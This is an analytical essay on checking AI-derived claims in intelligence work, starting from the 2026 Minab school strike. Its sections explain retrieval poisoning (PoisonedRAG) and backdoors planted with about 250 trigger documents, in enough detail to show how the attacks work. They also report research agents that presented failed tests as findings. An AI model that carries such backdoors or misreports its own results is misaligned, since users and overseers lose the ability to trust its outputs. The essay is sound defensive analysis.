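The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018, Bloomberg found, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. US databases still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. Central Command's officers later set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), The New York Times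 (2026) reported in March.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving planners only days to assess these targets. They used the Maven Smart System, software that the company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. It combines more than 150 data inputs, and it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day.

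Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target after that. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the classification stayed high throughout. Several reviews add little protection if every reviewer starts from the same record, because their agreement adds as little evidence as a repeated report does. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm might have started from a different question, such as who uses the building now, but cuts had shrunk the team from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

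Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives 168 as the minimum for everyone killed, the same number state media gave for children alone. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead to details on body bags and caskets, which supports part of the lists but doesn't settle the total.

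### What Maven did and did not do

No source shows that AI chose the target alone. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans kept the final decision. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who go further and blame people for the mistake.

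The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some of Central Command's staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no sign that its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to rely on them for things the contracts do not cover.

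After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but Bloomberg gives no figures for how many they catch or miss. The functions also make the old misunderstanding more likely, since staff now have a good reason to think that Maven will warn them. Somebody should put in writing who is responsible if Maven fails to warn staff about a problem.

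Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Both accounts could be true. Commanders may have set the warnings aside, while staff who worked in Maven saw no warning and assumed the record was sound. The two problems need different remedies, because better warnings would help the staff but not deter a commander who ignores them to get the list finished by evening.

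### What officials have published

In March, Hegseth said "we'll share it when we have it" about the truth of the strike, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the investigating officer had submitted findings to Central Command in April. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. By early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual full review of the imagery and other intelligence, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official told him the investigation was meant to replace that review.

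Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* reports that Cooper told Congress the school was on an active missile base, which is hard to reconcile with images of a fence and a separate entrance. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would force its release. On 22 November there was still no official explanation, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays The Atlantic. Outsiders can therefore check the satellite images themselves, but must rely on unnamed officials for the 2019 note, the ignored warnings and the reliance on Maven.

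A UN fact-finding mission published a non-binding report in September. According to Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

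Human Rights Watch explains that the law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that every target is military, or cancel or suspend the attack. What counts as feasible is much more debatable for a target that is moving or hidden under trees than for a fixed building whose playground had been visible in commercial images for eight years.

### How to find out whether a record is out of date

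A reviewer should first write down when someone last observed each fact that the action depends on. A record may carry several dates, such as when a satellite took the picture, when an analyst wrote the entry and when a program last copied the file, but only the date of the picture shows how old the fact is. The Pentagon is moving from an older targeting database, MIDB, to a newer one, MARS, and a copied record can look a month old even if it depends on a picture from 2013. Summaries written by language models can also hide a fact's age because they tend to put old and new facts in the same present tense. If nobody can find the date of the observation, the reviewer should treat the fact as old.

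The second question is what could have changed since then, and how quickly. If a missile launcher leaves its position after two days on average, at unpredictable times, the chance that it has gone six hours after a sighting is about 12%. If one building in a hundred changes its use each year, the chance that a record of a building's use is out of date takes 13 years to reach 12%, because 1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12.

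*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), relaying CNN, reports that before the war analysts updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order may look careless, but it was sensible for any single record because a launcher's position goes out of date much faster than a building's. Across a long list of fixed sites, however, many records can be out of date. At the rate assumed above, if 1,000 buildings have records 13 years old, about 120 of them have changed use. Few will have become schools, but nobody will know which ones without checking.

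Looking at one recent picture of each building for five minutes would take 83 hours, or one day for 14 analysts working six hours each. That assumes recent pictures exist and the change is visible from above. Analysts could see a football pitch, but probably not a clinic that has moved into an office block. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, says the first imagery of a target "is just the start" (The Intercept, 2026).

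Third, the reviewer should check whether another database disagrees. The best way is to search by location, such as for every entry within 200 metres of the coordinates, because another system may list the same building under a different name or number. In Minab, such a search could have found the 2019 note if the reviewer had access to the system that held it. If databases can't be connected because of secrecy, someone with access to both can run the search and report only whether they conflict.

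The analyst who wrote that note also needed a way to act on it, because a note only informs people who happen to read it. A *hold* would take the record off target lists until its owner had resolved the conflict. A mistaken hold protects a real command post, so the owner should have to answer within a fixed time.

That requires the record to have an owner, so the fourth question is who must refresh it and by when. In the public accounts of Minab, the DIA supplied the data, Central Command built the coordinates, Palantir provided the software, and some of the staff expected the software to find problems. Each could reasonably have thought that checking the date was somebody else's job. An agency can prevent this by giving every record a named owner and an expiry date. A record that passes its date drops off target lists unless the owner confirms it with a new observation. Commanders will sometimes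 have to use an expired record. If they must sign for each one separately, the signatures will at least show them and any investigator how many they have used.

### Fake images and fake people

None of these four questions helps much against someone who is lying. A forger can put yesterday's date on a picture and plant matching entries in two places.

In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025), a consultant on intelligence analysis, describes how AI agents have made it easier to plant false data. Influence campaigns used to need teams of people to write posts and run accounts. An agent can now create thousands of *synthetic personas*, invented people with consistent histories who post in several languages and talk to real users. It can also produce satellite images of military deployments that never happened, or news articles with invented sources. Krohley writes that Chinese state-sponsored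 groups already use agents in this way. He doesn't measure how often such material deceives an intelligence service, so his essay is better evidence that such deception is possible than of how common it is.

Fake personas are dangerous to an analyst mainly because they look like independent witnesses. If twelve accounts in a port town all mention soldiers unloading crates, but one program runs them all, they are a single hostile source. Reviewers can no longer identify such accounts by copied wording or empty histories, so they should look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as an account whose owner somebody has met in person, or a detail the service can check itself, like a road closure.

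The best check on a doubtful satellite image is usually another image. The reviewer can ask the named satellite operator for the original file, check the picture's time and angle against the satellite's orbit, and compare the picture with one that a different company took the same day. Software designed to detect AI-generated images may help to sort large numbers of pictures, but reviewers shouldn't rely on it alone to decide whether a picture is real, because forgers can test their pictures against it before they release them.

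When evidence is easy to forge, real evidence is also easier to dismiss. Asked about Minab in July, Trump said that pictures of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". Cohen notes that Trump gave no evidence. A reviewer should therefore ask for reasons from people who call a picture fake as well as from people who call it real.

### False articles placed where a model will find them

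An adversary can spread a claim by publishing an article that a chatbot will retrieve and repeat, even if the article persuades no human reader. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages and have few human visitors.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the network's effect on chatbots in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network Has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools Worldwide with Russian Propaganda*. It took 15 false stories that the network had spread and put each to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false story, 48% debunked it, and 18% did neither. In 56 answers,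 the chatbot linked directly to one of the network's articles.

In a later audit, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about similar claims and found much less disinformation. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, since two of NewsGuard's three versions pushed the chatbot towards the false story. Alyukov and colleagues also explain the failures differently, arguing that chatbots cite these sites mostly when reliable outlets have published little on a subject. They see little evidence that anyone has successfully manipulated the chatbots.

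This is less reassuring for an intelligence analyst than for a newspaper reader, because the analyst spends much of the day on subjects that reliable outlets don't cover, such as the cargo of one ship or the use of one building in a provincial town. An adversary may need to plant only a few articles on such a subject.

A laboratory experiment suggests that a few planted texts can be enough to change an AI system's answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added five false texts per question to document collections, some with millions of texts, and the models then gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. One part of each false text closely resembled the question, so that the search would rank the text near the top, and the other part supported the false answer. The system fetched five passages per question by default, so the false texts could take all five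 places. A system that fetches twenty would be harder to fill with false texts, though an attacker could add more of them.

A reviewer can use the same mechanism to look for planted texts. A passage that repeats the wording of a likely question almost exactly is suspicious, because people seldom write that way. The reviewer can also remove the suspect site from the collection and run the question again. If the claim disappears, it depended on that site alone. For internal collections, the agency should limit who can add documents and record who added each one.

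### Corrupted training data

An adversary can also try to corrupt a model before an agency uses it, by planting documents where developers collect training data. Many people assumed this would become impractical as models grew, because an attacker would have to control a fixed share of a growing training set.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger phrase and then gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trained model wrote gibberish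 whenever the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise.

Planting 100 documents did not work reliably, but planting 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 in a few weeks, or have a language model write them in an hour.

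It is uncertain how far this applies to intelligence work. Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice, but an adversary would rather have a model that describes one company's ships as innocent, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents could train a model to do that. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a real attacker would have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

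Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a flaw, because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger, and only the attacker knows what that is. Tracing doesn't help either, because a model can't cite the training document behind a fact it learned in training. An agency can reduce the risk by requiring a document for any decisive fact that a model supplies from memory before acting on it. If the agency trains its own image detectors, it can also record who labelled each picture and have a second team relabel a random sample. That would expose someone who had marked launchers as fuel trucks, if they had done it often enough for the sample to include some of those pictures.

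### Krohley's case for people on the ground

Krohley accepts that the US military will need AI agents to find and remove fake material, because people can't keep up with the volume, but he doesn't think that will be enough. His main proposal is to anchor analysis in *ground truth*, meaning what people have seen and heard for themselves in the place concerned.

The military already treats soldiers as sensors who collect data for others to interpret. Krohley wants them to do some of the interpreting. Units in the field would learn a common method, write regular reports in a fixed structure, and send them straight to the military's AI systems. Academics would work alongside the units instead of publishing long after the event. An analyst could then compare what the internet seems to show about a town with an account by someone who was there last week.

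This would help especially against fake personas, since a soldier who has walked through the port knows whether there are crates on the quay. But Krohley goes too far when he calls human observation the only reliable way to cut through the noise, because commercial satellite images were enough to show the playground in Minab.

A state often has no one in the places where it most needs ground truth. American soldiers couldn't walk around a town in southern Iran before the war, and a paid local source might have lied, as Curveball did about Iraq's weapons. Reports from the ground also go out of date. If they go straight into an AI system, the system may blend them with the material they are supposed to check. Each report would need to keep its own label and date so that an analyst can still read it separately.

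Krohley argues for the idea in his essay but reports no trial of it. A service could run one cheaply by taking 100 AI-derived claims about towns where it has people and asking those people to investigate the subject of each claim without showing them the system's output.

### What a signed photograph proves

Technology companies and news organisations have developed a standard for recording where a picture, video or sound recording came from. It is called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are known as Content Credentials. They work roughly like this:

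1. When a camera takes a picture, it computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the picture.
2. The camera adds details such as the time and its model, and signs the whole record with a secret key.
3. If someone crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds an entry for the edit, computes a new hash and signs again.
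4. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures, and looks up whether an organisation it trusts issued the keys.

If all this succeeds, the reader knows which key signed the file, what edits the software recorded, and that nobody has altered the file since the last signature. An intelligence service could use this to establish that a satellite image came from the company named on it, and that nobody added aircraft to the runway before the image arrived.

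The signature doesn't show that the picture depicts what someone claims it does. A camera will sign a photograph of an inflatable missile launcher, or of a screen displaying a fake image. The caption may also name the wrong town. A signed 2013 satellite image of the Minab compound would pass every step above, but an officer who relied on it would bomb a school.

The keys can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates behind its signing service after a photographer showed that he could use the multiple-exposure mode on its Z6III camera to sign a picture the camera had not taken. Such a file would have passed as authentic until Nikon acted, so a reviewer should check whether the issuer has since withdrawn the certificate, even for pictures verified months ago.

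A missing signature proves very little, because most phones and cameras in use don't sign pictures and many websites strip the record when someone uploads a file. The NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British partners recommended the standard in *Content Credentials* in January 2025, but cautioned that it would not solve the problem by itself. A service that ignored every unsigned picture would miss most of the pictures people take in a town like Minab.

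## Test the claim against evidence the system did not produce

A ship's manifest can be genuine and up to date without showing whether the 40 steel cylinders it lists are centrifuge parts. Someone has to inspect the cylinders to find out. This inspection is an *independent check*, a test whose result does not depend on the system that made the claim. An inspector can find that the cylinders are oxygen bottles even if a chatbot confidently identified them as centrifuge parts.

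A check isn't independent if the system supplies part of the answer. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent check, and neither is taking a new photograph if the vision model that mislabelled the old one also labels the new one. Using another company's model is somewhat better, but that model may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

### Which claims are easy to check

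Today's computers could not recover two 300-digit prime numbers from their product in a lifetime, but a laptop can confirm the two numbers in a fraction of a second once someone supplies them. Some AI-derived claims are also hard to produce but easy to check. Others are harder to check, and an agency can sort claims by that difficulty.

| Kind of claim | Independent check | When the answer comes | What may stay open |
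|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a formal proof | A program checks every step | Minutes or hours | Whether the formal theorem is the intended one |
| A flaw in software | Someone runs the attack on a copy | Hours or days | How serious the flaw is |
| A physical fact, such as a ship's cargo | A new photograph, inspection or experiment | Hours to months | Whether someone has moved or disguised the object |
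| A forecast | Waiting | On the date in the forecast | Whether the reasoning was sound or lucky |
| A judgement of intent | Only indirect ones | Perhaps never | Most of it |

When an AI system reports a software flaw, an officer hardly needs to trust the system, because someone can run the attack and see whether it works. Leaders often care most about intent, however, and a claim that a neighbour intends to invade can't be tested this way. The officer must instead rely on the sources, the reasoning and the system's past record.

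### What a machine-checked proof establishes

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took, on average, computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Intelligence services have a practical interest in this work because the codes that protect their messages depend on certain mathematical problems being hard. If a manuscript claimed a fast way to solve one of these problems, a service would want to know within days whether it was right, but experts usually need months or years to review a major proof.

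For many of the results, OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical argument. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a reviewer has to make sure that no "sorry" remains and that nobody has added an extra axiom. If the proof passes, the theorem in the code is true, barring a bug in Lean, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

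Other people can rerun the Lean code. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to measure how machine-written proofs differ from human ones. Writing the Lean version is usually most of the work. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

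Formal checking can catch mistakes that ordinary review misses. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, reports that several AI reviews missed gaps in its arguments. Translating the paper into Lean with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed the gaps on the second day. After eight days the model had formalised almost the whole paper, but a comparison with the manuscript then showed that two branches of the main theorem depended on assumptions the paper didn't make.

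### Compare the formal theorem with the intended one

Lean cannot detect an unwanted assumption of that kind, because a theorem with an extra assumption is still a theorem. Suppose a contractor has a formal proof that a drone's software will always keep it inside its assigned zone. If the proof assumes there is no wind, every step can be correct and the drone may still drift across a border.

Specialists make such slips too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean, without the proofs, and reviewed each one by hand. They then had AI models search for errors, examined the results themselves, and found mistakes in 11 of their 50 statements, which they fixed before release. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as printed because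 it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind.

The reviewer should therefore read the formal theorem and every definition it uses, and try the theorem on simple cases with known answers. In the drone example, setting the wind to 40 knots would expose the problem, because the theorem wouldn't apply.

The written proof can also differ from the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked ChatGPT to turn it into Lean. The right factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the faulty factors give −1. ChatGPT used the right factors without noting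 the change, and Lean accepted the result, but this did not confirm the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One bound in the manuscript requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code proves a weaker bound that requires five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't confirm everything in the manuscript, not that the manuscript is wrong. An engineer who reuses a formula from the middle of such a paper may therefore be relying on one that nobody has checked.

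They also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so a specialist reviewing a single theorem can still compare it with its formal version line by line.

### What mathematicians have found in the 722 manuscripts

Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest need human readers. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). One of those February attempts looked likely to be correct until experts criticised it, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

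One day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

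Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this isn't an error rate because nobody knows how many of the manuscripts experts have read closely. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. A mathematician at Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, so even finding a qualified reader may not be enough.

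The press also overstated how much the results had been checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an independent advisory group of mathematicians "confirmed" the results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI consulted the group about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

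Lean also doesn't test whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found published solutions that the person who maintains a list of such problems had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). In August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. An intelligence service that believes it alone knows how to break a code should search the literature before it relies on the method being secret.

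### How people confirm a software flaw

Suppose an AI system reports that an attacker could use a flaw in a program to read other people's files. A reviewer can test this in four steps:

1. Install the exact version of the program on an isolated computer.
2. Run the attack from the report and see whether it opens a file that should be out of reach.
3. Change the suspect piece of code and run the attack again. If it still works, the report has the wrong cause.
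4. Find out whether an outsider could reach that code on a normal installation, since this largely determines how serious the flaw is.

If the AI system also wrote the test, the reviewer has to read the test before relying on its result. A test can appear to succeed because it switches off a protection that every real user has on. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the flaw may exist even if this particular attack doesn't work.

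The largest public set of results comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has used to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read. By 22 May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for the ones in the two most serious categories, "high" and "critical":

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
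| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including some nobody had assessed | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Six independent security firms split most of the 1,752 reported flaws among themselves, and Anthropic assessed a few itself. They tried to reproduce each flaw, reassessed its severity and checked for existing fixes before anyone wrote to the maintainers. About 91% of the reported flaws were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had claimed. If an agency assigned its reviewers to whatever the model rated most dangerous, they would spend over a third of their time on false alarms and less serious flaws.

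Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which reports to assess. If it started with the clearest ones, the other 4,450 will contain more false alarms.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, is more critical in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, finds it suspicious that almost nothing has been repaired, and objects that Anthropic withholds details. He is right that outsiders cannot check the biggest number, the more than 10,000 serious flaws that some 50 partner organisations found in their own software. But Anthropic has a reasonable case for secrecy, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Repairs were also bound to be few at first, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and many reports were only weeks old.

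### Why repairs fall behind

Even so, the maintainers were overloaded. They took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Many maintainers are volunteers, and repairing a flaw without breaking something else requires someone who knows the code well.

Repairs go faster when an organisation owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a later public model, through Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has since said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

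False reports make the backlog worse. Anthropic says maintainers face a "deluge" of low-quality bug reports written by AI. If testing a report takes an hour and 91% of reports are real, as in the Mythos sample, maintainers spend about 66 minutes per real flaw. If only one report in 20 is real, they spend 20 hours. They can protect themselves by requiring every report to include a working attack, so that they can reject a report within a few minutes if its attack fails. Some maintainers prefer to see everything, and Anthropic sent out 1,129 unassessed reports at their request.

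After a defence ministry confirms a flaw, the flaw still has to be repaired. Until then, the ministry can take the affected computers off the internet or restrict who may use them. It should also guard its list of confirmed flaws, since an intruder who stole the list would know where to attack.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biology experiments take longer than running a program, and the results may support only part of a claim. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. An agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next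 to the gene for one of the 20, which resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had made the key observation more than a year earlier. The team had not published its work, but it had used Claude for coding and drafting and had shared findings with it. Mestre asked whether Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

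The announcement combines several claims that need different checks.

| Claim | What would settle it | Position so far |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA pattern exists | Looking it up in the databases | Nobody in the dispute denies it |
| It could be a new way to edit genes | Laboratory experiments | Nobody has shown what the system does |
| The finding was new | Published papers and dated laboratory records | Anthropic knows of no earlier publication; Mestre claims earlier unpublished work |
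| Claude found it without his work | Training records and a log of the search | Outsiders have only Anthropic's word |

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. One could test whether Claude needed that work by giving the same databases to a model from a company whose products Mestre never used. If that model found the pattern, Claude could have found it without his help, although this wouldn't prove that it did.

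Outside experts helped mainly by separating the claims. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results "very interesting" but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. In Anthropic's own news release, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing", which is much weaker than confirming it. Neither comment could settle who was first, because that depended on laboratory work that nobody outside Mestre's circle had seen. Intelligence reviewers have the same problem when another agency holds the relevant file.

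If the two groups worked independently, their agreement would be some evidence that the system matters. But if Claude learned of it from Mestre, they would count as one source, like two reports from the same defector.

### Two research papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) gave expert reviewers a better chance to judge an AI system's work. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two AI research papers that were still unpublished, so they could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

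They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses similar to the human researchers'. But they dropped their best ideas after small tests that could not have settled the matter, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unused.

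The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts but listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the work. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper.

The sample is very small. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but newer models may do better. Choosing the right expert should still be important. Two committees at a major AI conference disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions when they judged the same papers. The graders in this study had spent months on the exact question, so they could see which shortcuts mattered.

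An intelligence service could copy the method by asking its AI system a question that a team of analysts has just answered, before the team's answer goes into any database. The team would then grade the system's answer. This would take the analysts several days, so the service could do it only occasionally.

### Test rival explanations of the same evidence

Often a service has neither a program that can check a claim nor a team that already knows the answer, but it can still look for evidence that would distinguish the claim from competing explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, taught analysts a method for this called analysis of competing hypotheses. Its main idea is that evidence that fits every explanation supports none of them. The method might work as follows for the 40 cylinders.

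1. **List the rival explanations.** The cylinders could be centrifuge parts or bottles of gas for hospitals and welders. Someone who has not seen the AI system's answer should write the first list, because people who have seen an answer find it harder to think of others.
2. **Find an observation on which they differ.** Gas bottles have a valve at one end and centrifuge parts don't, so a close photograph would help.
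3. **Request that collection.** The request should give the place, the deadline and a question that doesn't mention centrifuges, such as "What is at the ends of the cylinders?"
4. **State beforehand what would refute the claim.** The analyst writes, with a date, "If there are valves, we withdraw the claim." Otherwise, when the photograph shows valves, someone will suggest that they are a disguise.

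Bayes' rule shows how much the choice of observation matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cylinders are centrifuge parts and a 90% chance that they are gas bottles.

| Possible observation | How likely with centrifuge parts | How likely with gas bottles | Chance of centrifuge parts if observed | If not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer calls again about "the cylinders" | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
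| The ship switches off its radio broadcast | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| A close photograph shows no valves | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |

Another intercepted call would add to the file without changing the probability that the claim is true. The photograph would raise or lower that probability a lot, so it is worth requesting even if it takes more effort to get.

The 67% is correct only if the list of possible cargoes is complete. Sections of steel pipe don't have valves either. If the analyst had given pipes a 10% chance at the start and gas bottles 80%, a photograph without valves would raise the chance of centrifuge parts to only 39%, and pipes would be slightly more likely. She would then need a second observation that separates centrifuge parts from pipes, such as whether the shipper packed the cylinders in padded cases or stacked them loose on deck.

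An adversary who expects the photograph can fit false valves. A better check is an observation that would be expensive to fake or that the adversary doesn't expect. If the consequences are serious, the analyst should ask for two such observations from different collectors.

Finding nothing is little evidence of absence if the search was weak, and the research agents made the mistake of treating it as more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a missile launcher is hidden in a forest, and one satellite pass has a 30% chance of showing it if it is there. After one empty picture, the chance that it is there is still 41%. After five, it falls to 14% if each pass is an independent chance to see it. But if a roof hides the launcher from the satellite, more pictures will not help.

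### Forecasts and intentions

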